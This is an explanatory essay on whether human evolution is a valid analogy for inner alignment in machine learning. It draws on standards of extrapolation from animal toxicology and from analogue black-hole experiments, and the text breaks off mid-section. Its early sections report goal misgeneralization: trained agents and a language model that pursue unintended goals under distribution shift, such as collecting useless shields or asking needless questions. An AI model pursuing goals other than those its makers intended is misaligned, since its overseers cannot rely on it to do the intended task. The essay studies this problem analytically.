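# How Much Can One Biological Case Tell Us About Machine Learning Alignment?

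## The question and the terms it needs

AI alignment is the study of how to build AI systems that pursue the goals their makers intend. People who work on it have long argued over what human evolution implies for it. Some conclude that evolution failed to give humans its "goal" of leaving descendants, because people use contraception. Others point to the world's population, about 8.2 billion as projected in the US Census Bureau's *World Population Day* (2026), and conclude that evolution succeeded.

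Both sides then apply their conclusion to machines. Those who think evolution failed infer that trained AI systems may well end up with goals nobody chose, while those who think it succeeded infer that training may work about as well as its makers hope. Whether a single biological history can support either inference depends partly on facts about biology and machine learning, and partly on when analogies are good arguments.

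### Natural selection and fitness

Natural selection occurs wherever the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions hold. *The Selfish Machine*, a philosophical paper on AI and natural selection, lists them as variation (individuals differ), differential fitness (some variants leave more descendants than others) and heritability (offspring inherit the differences). If thick fur helps foxes survive cold winters and cubs inherit their parents' fur, later generations will have thicker fur, even if no one aimed for that. Evolution's "goal" is shorthand for what this process favours.

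Natural selection favours inclusive genetic fitness ("fitness" for short). This is how well an organism's heritable traits spread through its own offspring and those of its relatives, compared with rival traits. Relatives count because they carry many of the same genes. A honey bee worker has no offspring, but she gathers pollen that helps feed her mother's larvae, and selection can favour this behaviour because the larvae are her relatives.

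Bill Hamilton introduced inclusive fitness in 1964, and *Inclusive Fitness and Kin Selection* (Rubin, 2024) explains how to calculate it. The calculation starts with the number of offspring an organism has and subtracts those it owes to help from its neighbours. It then adds the offspring the organism causes its neighbours to have, each multiplied by r, a measure of how closely related the neighbour is. If an animal has three young, one of them thanks to a sibling's help, and helps that sibling raise one more, its inclusive fitness is 2 + r × 1. For full siblings, r is one half, so the total is 2.5.

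The last part of the definition, about rival traits, matters because a trait spreads when its carriers do better than carriers of the alternatives, whether the population is growing or shrinking.

### Gradient descent

Most current AI systems are neural networks, which are large mathematical functions with many adjustable numbers called parameters. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (Hanada, 2026), a set of university lecture notes, begins with the task of telling cats from dogs. A colour picture of 100 by 100 pixels amounts to 30,000 numbers, and the network has to turn these into a 0 for a dog or a 1 for a cat. The programmer chooses a loss function, which is a formula for how wrong the network's answers are on a collection of labelled pictures. A training method then adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss, without anyone writing rules about features such as whiskers.

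The usual method is gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts every parameter a little in the direction that lowers the error. In symbols, one step is

θ_new = θ_old − η∇L(θ_old)

where θ stands for all the parameters together, L is the loss, ∇L records how steeply the loss rises with each parameter, and η is a small number that sets the size of the step. In reinforcement learning, where a system acts and receives a score called a reward, training raises the expected reward instead.

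The training criterion is whatever a process selects for or rewards, which is fitness in evolution and loss or reward in machine learning. Both processes apply their criterion to results. Two bears that eat the same meals are equally fit, even if one eats because it is hungry and the other because it wants descendants. A network's loss similarly depends on its answers, regardless of how it produced them internally.

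### The right criterion and the right goal

A trained system can go wrong because its makers picked a criterion that does not capture what they wanted, or because the system came to pursue something else even though the criterion was sound. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) introduced the terms now in use for these problems in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. Outer alignment is the match between the criterion and the makers' intentions, and inner alignment is the match between the trained system's actual goals and the criterion that shaped it. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that one system can have both faults, as when its makers reward slightly the wrong thing and the system then generalises badly from that.

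Hubinger and colleagues use the term "inner alignment" only for trained systems that search through possible actions or plans for those that score well on an objective stored inside the system. They call such a system a mesa-optimizer. A bottle cap does not qualify because it performs no search. It keeps water in a bottle because a designer chose its shape for that purpose.

Their toy example is an agent that learns to find its way through mazes in which every door happens to be red. The reward is 1 for reaching a door and 0 otherwise. In those mazes, a reward of 1 for reaching something red would give the same scores, so one cannot tell from the scores whether the agent seeks doors or red things. In a maze with blue doors and a few red objects, an agent that seeks doors would walk to a blue door, while one that seeks red things would walk just as skillfully to a red object.

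A distribution shift separates them. This is a change between the conditions in which a system took shape and those in which it acts. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) make the general point that two settings of a network's parameters can both do well on the training data but behave differently on new data. Which one training produces depends on chance, such as the random starting values of the parameters, and on the network's inductive biases, its built-in leanings towards some solutions over others. Good training scores are therefore compatible with either a match or a mismatch.

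Shah and colleagues drop the requirement of an inner search and define goal misgeneralization by behaviour. It occurs when a system in new conditions is still capable of the intended task but acts in a way that fits some other goal. A system that merely breaks down does not qualify. They gave Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, ten worked examples of sums, each with two unknown quantities that the model had to ask about before answering. The examples served as the training data, and Gopher's parameters stayed fixed. When given 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, it asked "What's 6?" It behaved as though the task were to ask the user at least one question first, although the instructions told it to answer once it knew all the values.

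A system can also cause a distribution shift through its own success. In another of their tests, an agent on a small grid gained points for collecting apples, lost points when monsters ran into it, and could pick up shields, each of which would destroy one monster. Training episodes lasted 25 steps, and monsters were nearly always present. In test episodes of 200 steps, the agent often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting useless shields, which left it less time to collect apples. Agents trained on 100-step episodes had experienced the monster-free stage and did not make this mistake. Humans have also made many of the conditions they now live in.

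### How evolution became the example

Natural selection has no programmer, so there is no intention that fitness could match or fail to match. Evolution has a counterpart only to the gap between criterion and goals, which is why it comes up in discussions of inner alignment.

The comparison is older than the terms used to describe it. According to the LessWrong Wiki's *Optimization daemons*, Wei Dai raised a similar idea on a mailing list in December 2003, and an Arbital article from about 2016 discussed "optimization daemons". Humans are the standard example, since natural selection produced them and they have goals of their own. Hubinger and colleagues thought the term misleading and hoped to replace it, but they kept the example. They write that, to a first approximation, evolution selects organisms for fitness. Plants and most other organisms carry out responses that selection has favoured,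 whereas human brains search for ways to reach goals, and people rarely count the frequency of their own genes among those goals. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a person deciding not to have children.

They warn in a footnote that the comparison will probably not hold up under intense scrutiny, and offer it as "an evocative analogy (and, to some extent, an existence proof)".

### The form of the argument

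The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives the general pattern of an analogical argument. A source, the system already studied, resembles a target, the system in question, in certain known respects. The source has some further feature, so we infer that the target has that feature or a similar one. When the inference is about what causes what, it is called extrapolation.

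*Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target*, an essay that goes on to dispute the argument, summarises the pessimistic version in three steps. Evolution optimised humans for fitness. Humans did not end up explicitly optimising for fitness; they use contraception, for example. So if we optimise an AI for something, we should not expect it to optimise explicitly for that thing. Laid out in two columns, the argument looks like this:

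| | Source: human evolution | Target: trained AI |
|---|---|---|
| Shaping process | Natural selection | Gradient descent |
| Training criterion | Fitness | Loss or reward |
| Shared feature | The criterion applies to results, whatever motives lie behind them | The same |
| Projected outcome | People pursue other things, sometimes at the cost of fitness | The system pursues something other than its criterion |

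The optimistic argument keeps the first three rows but changes the outcome in the last row to one that is good when judged by the criterion.

A long list of shared features does not make such an argument good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example from the philosopher Peter Achinstein. "Has the same colour as", said of swans, obeys the same logical rules as "is congruent with", said of line segments. Swans of one colour tend to gather in groups, but it would be absurd to expect congruent lines to do so. The philosopher Mary Hesse therefore required a causal link, inside the source, between the shared features and the outcome. That may be too strict. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin predicted that pointed metal rods would attract lightning, based on a dozen properties that lightning shared with electricity in the laboratory, although he knew of no mechanism that connected them.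 But such an argument still needs some reason to think the similarities are relevant.

Differences need the same treatment. Gradient descent sets a network's parameters directly, while evolution, as Hubinger and colleagues note, selects DNA, which shapes the brain only indirectly. Counting differences cannot settle whether this one changes the outcome.

### Three strengths of conclusion

How much support an analogy needs depends on what it is meant to show. People might use the analogy between evolution and AI to conclude that a mismatch between goals and criterion is possible, that it is likely, or that a mismatch of a certain kind and size will occur. Each conclusion needs more support than the one before.

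One case is enough to prove that something is possible. If humans pursue ends other than fitness, then at least one process that selects by results has produced minds that do not pursue what it selects for. Concluding that gradient descent can do this too also requires assuming that nothing about gradient descent rules it out. Optimists can offer an existence proof as well, since the size of the human population would show that a great leap in intelligence need not end badly by the standard of fitness. A person can accept both claims and still have no idea which outcome to expect from AI.

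The claim that a mismatch is likely describes a tendency, and a single history can't show how often something happens. Someone who has seen a coin land heads once knows that heads is possible but almost nothing about whether the coin is fair. Support for a tendency has to come from more cases or from a known mechanism that also operates in machine learning. Hubinger and colleagues suggest a mechanism in which selection could give humans simple aims, such as getting food and avoiding pain, that went along with fitness in the ancestral environment and took much less calculation to pursue. A child who cared only about spreading its genes would have to work out that a stubbed toe slightly lowers its chances of reproducing twenty years later. If this saving in calculation explains human motives, it might shape neural networks too. But they also mention a cause that seems specific to biology, which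 is that early humans could not see or hear any evidence that DNA existed. The more of the human mismatch this second cause explains, the less the human case supports a tendency in machines.

A specific prediction also states what kind of outcome to expect and how large it will be. *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, an essay on the optimistic side, takes its opponents to be predicting complete failure that ends in human extinction. It argues that human success, translated to AI, would correspond to the best future anyone has hoped for. Both claims are about magnitude. To infer a magnitude in the target from the source, one has to know which quantities in the two correspond, and by what rule. Engineers sometimes know this. They can predict the stresses in a twisted structure by measuring water flowing through a system of pipes, because equations of the same form describe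 both.

An analogy that at first suggests only a possibility can become stronger, but the support usually comes from work outside the analogy. In 1934 the pharmacologist Schaumann noticed that a new compound, meperidine, made the tails of mice curl into an S, an effect previously seen only with morphine. He guessed that it might also have morphine's narcotic effects. Tests on rats, rabbits, dogs and eventually people were needed to show that meperidine was an effective painkiller.

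## Laboratory animals: when one species predicts another

Doctors could test meperidine in patients after rats and rabbits because it was a promising painkiller, but they are not allowed to feed people a suspected poison to see whether it causes cancer. Toxicologists therefore depend on animal tests, and the results sometimes differ between species. Their methods for deciding which species' results to rely on can also serve as standards for arguments that draw conclusions about AI from evolution, because AI is also hard to examine when many of the systems in question do not exist yet.

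### A poison that harms rats and spares mice

Moulds that grow on maize and peanuts produce a poison called aflatoxin B1. It came to light in 1960, when contaminated peanut meal killed turkeys across Europe. *Species Differences in the Biotransformation of Aflatoxin B1* (Eaton, Williams and Coulombe, 2025) reviews how differently animals respond to it. Rainbow trout are among the most sensitive. In one experiment, 70% of trout fed a diet containing 8 parts per billion of aflatoxin had liver tumours a year later. Rats also get liver cancer from it. Swiss mice, a standard laboratory strain, got no tumours even at 150,000 parts per billion.

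Liver cancer is more common in people who eat food contaminated with aflatoxin, but this alone does not show that aflatoxin is the cause. *Aflatoxin B1* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) notes that the regions with the highest risk have both heavy exposure and widespread hepatitis B, which also leads to liver cancer. A trial that gave aflatoxin to randomly chosen people would separate the two causes, but it would be unethical. Tests on rats and mice give opposite answers, so using them to predict the effect in people requires knowing which species humans resemble. The philosopher Daniel Steel uses this case as a running example in *Across the Boundaries*, his 2007 book on extrapolation.

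### Simple induction

Simple induction is Steel's name for the rule that what holds in the source also holds in the target, unless there is a specific reason to think otherwise. If we start from rats, the rule leads us to conclude that aflatoxin causes liver cancer in humans, but if we start from mice, we conclude that it does not. We can't use kinship to choose between these conclusions, since rats and mice are equally distant relatives of ours.

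In *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*, a review of Steel's book, Trott points out that the rule makes extrapolation easier the less anyone knows about the two systems, because only known differences block the inference. The rule also doesn't help determine which of the many differences between an animal and humans matter.

Simple induction from one species to another often gives a correct rough guess. Gold, Manley and Ames (1992) report in *Extrapolation of Carcinogenicity Between Species* that a chemical that causes cancer in one rodent species also does so in a second about 75% of the time. Some of the disagreement is due to chance, because each experiment uses few animals. But rats and mice are closely related, and the experiments on them are similar. A 1993 National Academies report cites a suggestion that agreement between rats and mice may be the upper limit for agreement between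 rodents and humans.

The 75% figure alone also does not show how much a result in one species helps predict the result in another. If three quarters of all the chemicals tested caused cancer in mice, a positive result in rats would not change the odds that a chemical causes cancer in mice.

### The extrapolator's circle

A better rule would require evidence that the same mechanism operates in both species, but this creates a problem that Steel calls the extrapolator's circle. To show that humans and rats share the whole mechanism by which aflatoxin causes cancer, researchers would need to know how it causes cancer in humans, and if they already knew that, they would not need to study rats.

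Economists face the same difficulty when they ask whether a programme that worked in one population will work in another. *Extrapolation of causal effects* (Khosrowi, 2019) argues that several recent methods for predicting this need so much information about the new population that one could work out the effect from that information alone.

Arguments about AI can be circular in the same way. If someone shows that training resembles evolution by first establishing what goals trained systems end up with, the comparison with evolution adds nothing to what we already know about those goals.

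### Comparing the stages

Steel's solution is comparative process tracing. Researchers break the process into stages, use the source to learn which stages could change the outcome, and compare the source and target only at those stages.

Aflatoxin does no harm until the liver changes it. First, cytochrome P450 enzymes add oxygen to the molecule and turn it into a reactive form called an epoxide. Second, other enzymes called glutathione S-transferases attach the epoxide to glutathione, a small molecule that neutralises it. Third, any epoxide that escapes binds to the DNA of liver cells and forms attachments called adducts. Fourth, cells copy the damaged DNA wrongly, and the mutations that accumulate can lead to cancer.

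The table sets out what Eaton and colleagues report for the first three stages.

| Stage | Mouse | Rat | Human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liver makes the reactive epoxide | Nearly twice the rat's rate | About three times the human rate | Slowest of the three |
| Enzymes neutralise the epoxide | About 50 times the rat's activity | Low activity | Little or no measurable activity |
| Epoxide binds to liver DNA | 1.2% of the rat's level | High | Adducts form in liver cells and appear in the urine of exposed people |

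Mouse liver makes the dangerous molecule fastest, so comparing only the first stage would wrongly suggest that mice are at the greatest risk. Mice stay healthy because they neutralise nearly all of the molecule, whereas rats and humans mostly can't. Since humans resemble rats at the stage where rats and mice differ, Steel concludes that the rat is the better model.

Researchers tested the importance of this stage by giving mice drugs that used up their glutathione and blocked the production of more. The amount of aflatoxin bound to the animals' DNA rose thirtyfold. Steyn, Pitout and Purchase (1971), in *A Comparative Study on Aflatoxin B1 Metabolism in Mice and Rats*, had already found that mice turned the poison into three unknown compounds that rats did not produce. That showed that the two species handled aflatoxin differently, but it took experiments like the one with glutathione to show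 which difference protected the mice.

The method avoids the circle because it doesn't require knowledge of every stage in humans. *Extrapolating from model organisms in pharmacology*, a philosophical paper on drug research, describes how to look for a bottleneck, a stage through which all earlier stages must exert their influence. If source and target match from the bottleneck onwards, differences before it don't matter. DNA adducts come close to being such a bottleneck for aflatoxin. Researchers can detect them in the urine of people who have already eaten contaminated food, so they don't need to give anyone the toxin.

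Rats and humans do differ before that point. According to Eaton and colleagues, the enzyme CYP1A2 makes most of the epoxide in human liver at the doses people get from food, while the corresponding enzyme in rats seems to make little of it. A list of differences between the species would include this one, but it doesn't affect whether aflatoxin causes cancer in humans, because both sets of enzymes make the same epoxide.

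The same reasoning applies to the difference between DNA and network parameters. Anyone who thinks this difference undermines the comparison between evolution and training has to show that it changes something at a later stage that affects which goals the system ends up with.

### How large an effect carries over

Steel also reports that humans form more adducts than rats do, and concludes that the effect in rats would be a lower bound on the effect in humans. Trott notes that this step is weak because the human figures came from cells in a dish and the rat figures from living animals. The conclusion also fits poorly with more recent evidence. In a comparison of mouse, rat and human liver cells that Yu and colleagues describe, the rat cells had the most adducts.

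Toxicologists have a method for dealing with the mismatch between cells and living animals. Sutter (1995) describes it as the parallelogram approach and traces it to proposals that Sobels made in the late 1970s. It uses three things that researchers can measure to estimate a fourth that they can't. In its simplest form the estimate is

damage in living humans ≈ damage in human cells × (damage in living rats ÷ damage in rat cells)

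If living rats suffer twice as much damage as rat cells in a dish, researchers double the figure for human cells to estimate the damage in living humans. This assumes that the ratio is the same in both species, which needs its own evidence.

So the rat evidence supports the claim that aflatoxin can cause liver cancer in humans much better than it supports any estimate of how much cancer it causes. An argument that uses human evolution to predict the size of a mismatch in AI would need something like the parallelogram.

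### What a known mechanism can miss

Even a well-understood mechanism can mislead. Jeremy Howick, Paul Glasziou and Jeffrey Aronson gave four reasons in a 2013 paper, *Problems with Using Mechanisms to Solve the Problem of Extrapolation*. Knowledge of mechanisms is usually incomplete, findings from controlled laboratory conditions may not apply outside them, and mechanisms can behave paradoxically. The extrapolator's circle also remains, since one has to know something about the target's mechanism to compare it. They still thought that such knowledge could reduce the problem of extrapolation, though not remove it.

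The drug TGN1412 shows how incomplete knowledge of a drug's mechanisms can lead to harm. It was an antibody that activated T cells, a type of immune cell, by binding to a receptor on their surface. Monkeys have a receptor whose outer part is identical to the human one, and they tolerated the drug well. According to *Extrapolating from model organisms in pharmacology*, researchers then gave six volunteers one five-hundredth of the dose that had been safe in monkeys. The volunteers had a runaway immune reaction called a cytokine storm. A likely explanation is that the cells that drove the reaction in humans carry the receptor, while the same type of cell in monkeys lacks it. The mechanism that researchers had studied was present in humans, but the drug also acted through another one.

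The paper calls this general problem masking. When a cause affects an outcome by several routes, knowing one of them does not tell us the overall result, because another may cancel or amplify its effect. The paper therefore argues that a causal claim normally needs both evidence of a mechanism and evidence that the cause and the outcome are correlated.

Laboratory conditions can also mislead in a less obvious way. At high concentrations of aflatoxin, a different human enzyme, CYP3A4, makes most of the epoxide. Eaton and colleagues criticise one group of researchers for concluding that CYP3A4 was the main enzyme at all concentrations, when the group had tested none below 25 micromolar. At 0.1 micromolar, which is closer to what a person's liver would be exposed to, CYP1A2 makes over 95% of the epoxide in models based on another group's measurements. This resembles a distribution shift, from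 high concentrations in the laboratory to low ones in the body.

Statins, now among the standard drugs for preventing heart disease, illustrate the kind of paradox Howick and colleagues had in mind. The first statin, compactin, blocks an enzyme that the body uses to make cholesterol. When researchers gave it to rats, the animals' cholesterol hardly changed, and the company nearly abandoned the drug. Rat livers had responded by making more of the enzyme, which cancelled the drug's effect, but compactin worked in dogs and monkeys. The failure in rats was a poor guide to humans, as a success in one species can also be.

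A mechanism that looks important sometimes makes no difference. Rats have an enzyme that breaks down one of aflatoxin's harmful products, and scientists suspected that more of the enzyme would protect them. They bred two lines of rats that made 8 and 18 times the usual amount. The rats broke down more of the product but were no better protected against liver damage or the early signs of cancer.

An intervention can also change the mechanism it relies on. Steel cites the anthropologist James Scott's account of an irrigation project in a Malaysian village. The project let farmers grow two rice crops a year instead of one, and at first both landowners and labourers were better off. But growing two crops left less time to harvest each one, so landowners began renting combine harvesters, and labourers earned less. An economist who fully understood the village before the project could still have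 predicted the wrong result.

One partial remedy is to use many sources that differ from each other, which *Extrapolating from model organisms in pharmacology* calls robustness analysis. Early experiments showed that feeding rabbits cholesterol damaged their arteries. Researchers found the same result in other species, but not in rats or dogs. If animals with very different bodies respond in the same way, the peculiarities of any one of them are unlikely to explain the response. Explaining the exceptions can also reveal what might block the effect in humans. Human evolution is a single source, so it can't be checked this way on its own.

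### A stricter standard

The philosophers Hugh LaFollette and Niall Shanks, critics of much animal research, proposed a demanding test in the 1990s and developed it in their 1996 book *Brute Science*. Under their test, an animal counts as a causal analogue model of humans only if it meets three conditions. The features it shares with humans must be causal, those features must be causally connected in the animal to the outcome researchers want to extrapolate to humans, and there must be no causally relevant differences between the animal and humans. An animal that fails the test may still suggest hypotheses, but results from it are not evidence that the same thing happens in people.

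The first two conditions are close to Mary Hesse's demand for a causal link. The third is new, and taken strictly it rules out nearly every model. Rats make the epoxide faster than humans do, which affects how much damage a given dose causes. Even humans would not be good models of each other. Among the 14 human livers in one study, the ability to neutralise the epoxide varied 58-fold. About half of all people lack a gene called GSTM1, and liver cells from people who have it formed a third as many adducts as cells from people who don't.

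*Models and mechanisms* states the challenge for Steel's approach, which is to show how extrapolation can be justified "even when there are causally relevant differences". The answer is to judge each difference against the particular claim. Rats produce epoxide faster than humans do, but this doesn't threaten the claim that aflatoxin causes liver cancer, because humans also produce epoxide and also fail to neutralise it. The same difference would invalidate a claim that a certain dose will cause a certain number of tumours. A causal disanalogy is therefore a difference that would change the outcome in question, so one must specify the outcome before identifying any disanalogies.

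This version of the third condition is still hard to meet. People have to look for differences that would overturn their claim, and the TGN1412 researchers did not know about the difference that overturned theirs until the drug was given to humans. But this version does give both sides of an argument something definite to dispute.

### Shared ancestry as a licence

Biologists often extrapolate from one species to another without comparing their mechanisms. In the early twentieth century, Thomas Hunt Morgan and his students worked out basic rules of heredity in fruit flies and applied them to moths, pigeons, cats and plants. In *Model Organisms are not (Theoretical) Models*, Levy and Currie argue that shared ancestry justified this. If several related species have a trait, their common ancestor probably had it, and its other descendants have probably kept it. The inference is safest for basic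 features of cells and bodies, which evolution rarely changes.

One example is the colossal squid, which lives so deep that biologists have no live specimens to study. Rui Rosa and Brad Seibel estimated its metabolism from measurements of smaller squid in the same family. They concluded that it needs far less food than other top predators in the southern oceans, and so probably waits for its prey instead of chasing it.

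The philosopher Marcel Weber also treats a laboratory organism as a sample of the wider group it is related to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Model Organisms* (2026) notes that he particularly emphasizes scientists' ability to intervene on such organisms and so discover what causes what. On this view, experiments establish the causal claim in the fly or the mouse, and shared ancestry gives a reason to expect it to hold in related species.

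Ankeny and Leonelli, in *Model Organisms*, accept that ancestry matters but deny that it is enough. Their example is the use of mice to study alcoholism. Despite their shared ancestry with humans, mice avoid alcohol when they can drink water. Researchers had to agree on what would count as a mouse version of the disorder. The animals should drink alcohol by choice and for its effect as a drug, be willing to work for it, and show tolerance and withdrawal. Researchers could not get these criteria from ancestry, and without them they could not have told whether a drinking mouse was a model of a human alcoholic.

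Closely related animals can respond very differently to the poison aflatoxin. *Rapid birth-death evolution and positive selection in detoxification-type glutathione S-transferases in mammals* traces the mouse's resistance to a single enzyme. Mice without the gene for it lose their protection. The rat's version is 86% identical but does almost nothing against aflatoxin. Scientists had to change six of its amino acids to give it clear activity, and even the best combination of changes left it 6.6 times weaker than the mouse enzyme. Animals of the same species can differ too. *Alpha-Class Glutathione S-Transferases in Wild Turkeys (Meleagris gallopavo)* (Kim, Bunderson and colleagues, 2013) reports that wild turkeys can neutralise the toxic epoxide formed from aflatoxin and resist the poison fairly well, whereas domestic turkeys are among the most vulnerable animals known.

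Biologists can also engineer similarities between species that do not come from shared ancestry. They transplant human cells or tissues into mice with weakened immune systems, then use these "humanised" mice to study human tumours or immune cells inside a living animal. Extrapolation from these mice to humans relies largely on this engineering.

Common ancestry gives a reason to expect similarity before anyone has checked for it. That reason is strong for the basic machinery of cells and weak for a particular animal's response to a particular poison. Arguments from evolution to AI lack even the weak reason, because a network trained by gradient descent has no common ancestor with any animal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises this point about using neural networks as stand-ins for animals, and it applies equally to using animals as stand-ins for networks. If two squid species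 share one trait, common descent makes it likelier that they share others. Natural selection and gradient descent have no such connection, so each further resemblance between them needs its own evidence.

Levy and Currie describe another justification for extrapolating from one species to others, which they call circumstantial evidence. Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley discovered how nerve impulses work by studying a very large nerve fibre in squid. They thought the same mechanism probably operated in other species because sodium and potassium were already known to have similar effects in frogs, crustaceans and other organisms. Similar partial evidence about training could support a conclusion about machine learning drawn from evolution, if someone found it.

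Researchers can also use an organism as an analogue of something unrelated to it. William Ratcliff and colleagues bred yeast under conditions that favoured larger size, and the cells evolved to grow in clumps. They wanted to learn how multicellular life could begin, and chose yeast because it was convenient. Such an experiment depends on the analogue matching its target in the features that matter. The same is true of arguments from human evolution to gradient descent, and of the laboratory analogues of black holes that physicists build, which share equations with real black holes.

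### How often animal results hold up

The record of animal research should show how far to trust such arguments, but the record itself is open to dispute. In *Genomic Responses in Mouse Models Poorly Mimic Human Inflammatory Diseases* (2013), Junhee Seok and colleagues compared gene activity in people with severe burns, injuries or exposure to a bacterial toxin with gene activity in mice that had suffered similar harm. They checked whether the genes whose activity had changed significantly in humans had changed in the same way in mice. The match was close to random, and the mouse results accounted for between 0% and 10% of the variation in the human ones.

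Two years later Keizo Takao and Tsuyoshi Miyakawa analysed the same data and reached the opposite conclusion in *Genomic Responses in Mouse Models Greatly Mimic Human Inflammatory Diseases*. They looked only at genes that had changed significantly in both species. Between 77% and 93% of these had changed in the same direction, and the correlations ranged from 0.43 to 0.68.

Both sets of figures can be correct. Suppose that 1,000 genes respond in patients, that 200 of them also respond in mice, and that 170 of those change in the same direction in both species. The mouse response then matches the direction of the human response for 85% of the genes that respond in both species, but for only 17% of the genes that respond in patients. How each team reported its results also widened the gap. Seok and colleagues gave the square of the correlation, which makes a modest relationship look smaller,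 since a correlation of 0.3 becomes 0.09.

Which figure matters depends on what a researcher wants to learn from the mice. Takao and Miyakawa left out all the genes that fail to respond in mice. That is reasonable for testing whether a response that both species show works in a similar way, but it hides much of the failure if the question is whether mice reproduce the human response as a whole. Neither figure shows how well someone with only mouse data could predict what will happen in people, because both teams used human results to decide which genes to include.

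A 2024 analysis by Benjamin Ineichen and colleagues combined 122 reviews covering 367 treatments for 54 human diseases. Half of the treatments tested in animals went on to a study in humans, 40% reached a randomised controlled trial, and 5% won regulatory approval. Approval typically came ten years after the animal studies. Yet positive findings in animal and human studies agreed 86% of the time.

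The 5% can make animal studies look less reliable than they are. A treatment can fail to win approval because it costs too much, has side effects or works less well than an existing drug, even if the animal studies were right that it has an effect. The 86% may err in the other direction, because it covers only treatments that someone thought promising enough to try in people. We can infer little from it about how the rest would have done.

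The same temptation exists in the debate over evolution. Someone who has already decided whether evolution succeeded can then choose which fact to cite, birth rates under contraception or the size of the human population, even though both are facts about the same species.

### Five questions to ask of a biological case

These disputes suggest five questions for anyone who argues from a biological case to trained AI.

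1. What causal claim does the argument carry over? "Humans are like rats" is too vague to test, while "aflatoxin causes liver cancer" is a claim that could be true in one species and false in another. "Evolution failed at alignment" is vague in the same way. A usable claim would name a feature of the shaping process and say what it does to the goals of whatever the process shapes.

2. Do we know the mechanism in the source? With mice, scientists could remove the glutathione and watch the damage increase. Nobody can rerun human evolution with one condition changed, so a proposed explanation of human motives needs support from elsewhere, such as other species or simulations.

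3. Is that mechanism present in the target at the stages that matter? The parts may differ, as the enzymes of rats and humans do, provided that they do the same job. Here AI researchers have an advantage over toxicologists, since they can train a network, change one condition and train it again.

4. Is there a causal disanalogy? It is not enough to point out that brains are made of cells or that evolution took millions of years. The critic should say how the difference would change the outcome named in the first question. The person making the argument, for their part, should look for differences of this kind before relying on the analogy.

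5. Did the measure of the outcome come before the verdict? If someone would have counted a small human population as evidence that evolution failed, then a large one can count as evidence that it succeeded. If they would have switched to another measure, the population figure was never a test.

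## Analogue black holes: whether shared equations are enough

Natural selection and gradient descent have no common origin, but the equations that describe them look alike, and people sometimes cite this as a reason to extrapolate from one to the other. Physicists and philosophers have argued for years over a similar inference, from flowing fluids to black holes, which no one can experiment on.

### A horizon for sound

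In 1974 Stephen Hawking calculated that black holes should give off a faint thermal glow, now known as Hawking radiation. No one has detected it. Crowther, Linnemann and Wüthrich (2018) explain in *What we cannot learn from analogue experiments* that a black hole of the kind astronomers observe would be millions of times colder than the microwave radiation that fills space, which would hide its glow.

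In 1981 the physicist William Unruh proposed looking for the same effect in a fluid. If a bathtub had a loudspeaker below its drain, and the water going down the drain moved faster than sound travels through water, no sound from the speaker could get out. The place where the flow reaches the speed of sound is a horizon for sound, as the edge of a black hole is for light. Physicists call such a fluid a "dumb hole", in the old sense of "mute".

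The resemblance is mathematical. Physicists describe space and time around a black hole with a formula for distances called a metric. Balbinot and Fabbri (2025), in *Some considerations on BEC analogue black holes*, set it beside the corresponding formula for sound in a moving fluid. In one dimension they are

black hole: ds² = −(c² − V²)dt² − 2V dx dt + dx²

fluid: ds² = (n/mc_s) × [−(c_s² − v²)dt² − 2v dx dt + dx²]

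In the first line, c is the speed of light and V depends on the strength of gravity. In the second, c_s is the speed of sound, v is the speed of the flow, n is the fluid's density and m is the mass of one of its atoms. Apart from the factor in front, the second line is the first with c_s in place of c and v in place of V. Waves obey the same equation in both systems, and each system has a horizon, where V equals c in the first and v equals c_s in the second.

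Hawking's calculation needs only the metric and the wave equation, so it also works for the fluid. It predicts that phonons, which are tiny packets of sound, will stream away from the horizon with a temperature T given by

k_B T = (ħ/2π) × d(v − c_s)/dx

where k_B and ħ are constants of nature and the last factor measures how abruptly the flow overtakes sound at the horizon.

Jeff Steinhauer tested this in a Bose-Einstein condensate, a gas so cold that its atoms move together as one quantum wave. In *Observation of quantum Hawking radiation and its entanglement* (2015), he reported the first sighting of phonons that arose spontaneously at such a horizon. Ulf Leonhardt examined the evidence in *Questioning the recent observation of quantum Hawking radiation* (2016) and had "severe doubts" about it.

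Steinhauer's group then repeated the measurement with improved apparatus. *Observation of thermal Hawking radiation at the Hawking temperature* (Muñoz de Nova, Golubkov and colleagues, 2018) describes a condensate of 8,000 rubidium atoms that flowed over a step made with laser light. The atoms moved slower than sound before the step (0.23 millimetres per second against 0.52) and faster than sound beyond it (0.90 against 0.31). According to Hawking's theory, phonons should appear in pairs, one on each side of the horizon, so the team looked for matching density ripples on the two sides. Over 7,400 runs, the ripples matched as the theory predicts for a temperature of 0.35 billionths of a degree above absolute zero. Hawking's formula gave the same temperature for this flow, and the team had adjusted nothing to make the two agree. *Spontaneous Hawking radiation and beyond* (Kolobov, Golubkov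 and colleagues, 2019) reports a later experiment in which the radiation stayed roughly constant for a time, as it would around an unchanging black hole.

### Where the shared equation fails

The wave equation for the condensate is an approximation that works only for ripples much longer than the "healing length", the scale below which the condensate stops behaving like a smooth fluid. Physicists know the more exact equations, so they can check when the comparison with black holes gives the right answer.

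Balbinot and Fabbri report that Hawking's formula correctly predicts the condensate's temperature when the healing length is much shorter than the distance over which the flow speeds up. Outside that range, the formula can be badly wrong. If the flow changes speed suddenly, the formula gives an infinite temperature, while the exact equations give a finite one. Some flows cross the speed of sound so gently that the formula gives a temperature of zero. The matching black hole would give off no steady radiation, but the condensate still emits phonons.

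Hawking's original calculation has a similar weak point. If we trace the radiation back towards the black hole, its frequency climbs without limit and soon passes the range in which anyone trusts the equations. Physicists call this the trans-Planckian problem. They can resolve it for the condensate by using the physics of the atoms, but for a black hole they would need a theory of quantum gravity, which they don't have.

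### Can a fluid confirm anything about black holes?

Radin Dardashti, Karim Thébault and Eric Winsberg argued in 2017 that experiments on analogue black holes can support claims about real ones, but only if there are independent reasons to think that the effect does not depend on what the system is made of. Physicists call such an effect universal. For example, metals and fluids can follow the same mathematical pattern as they change phase, although their atoms have little in common.

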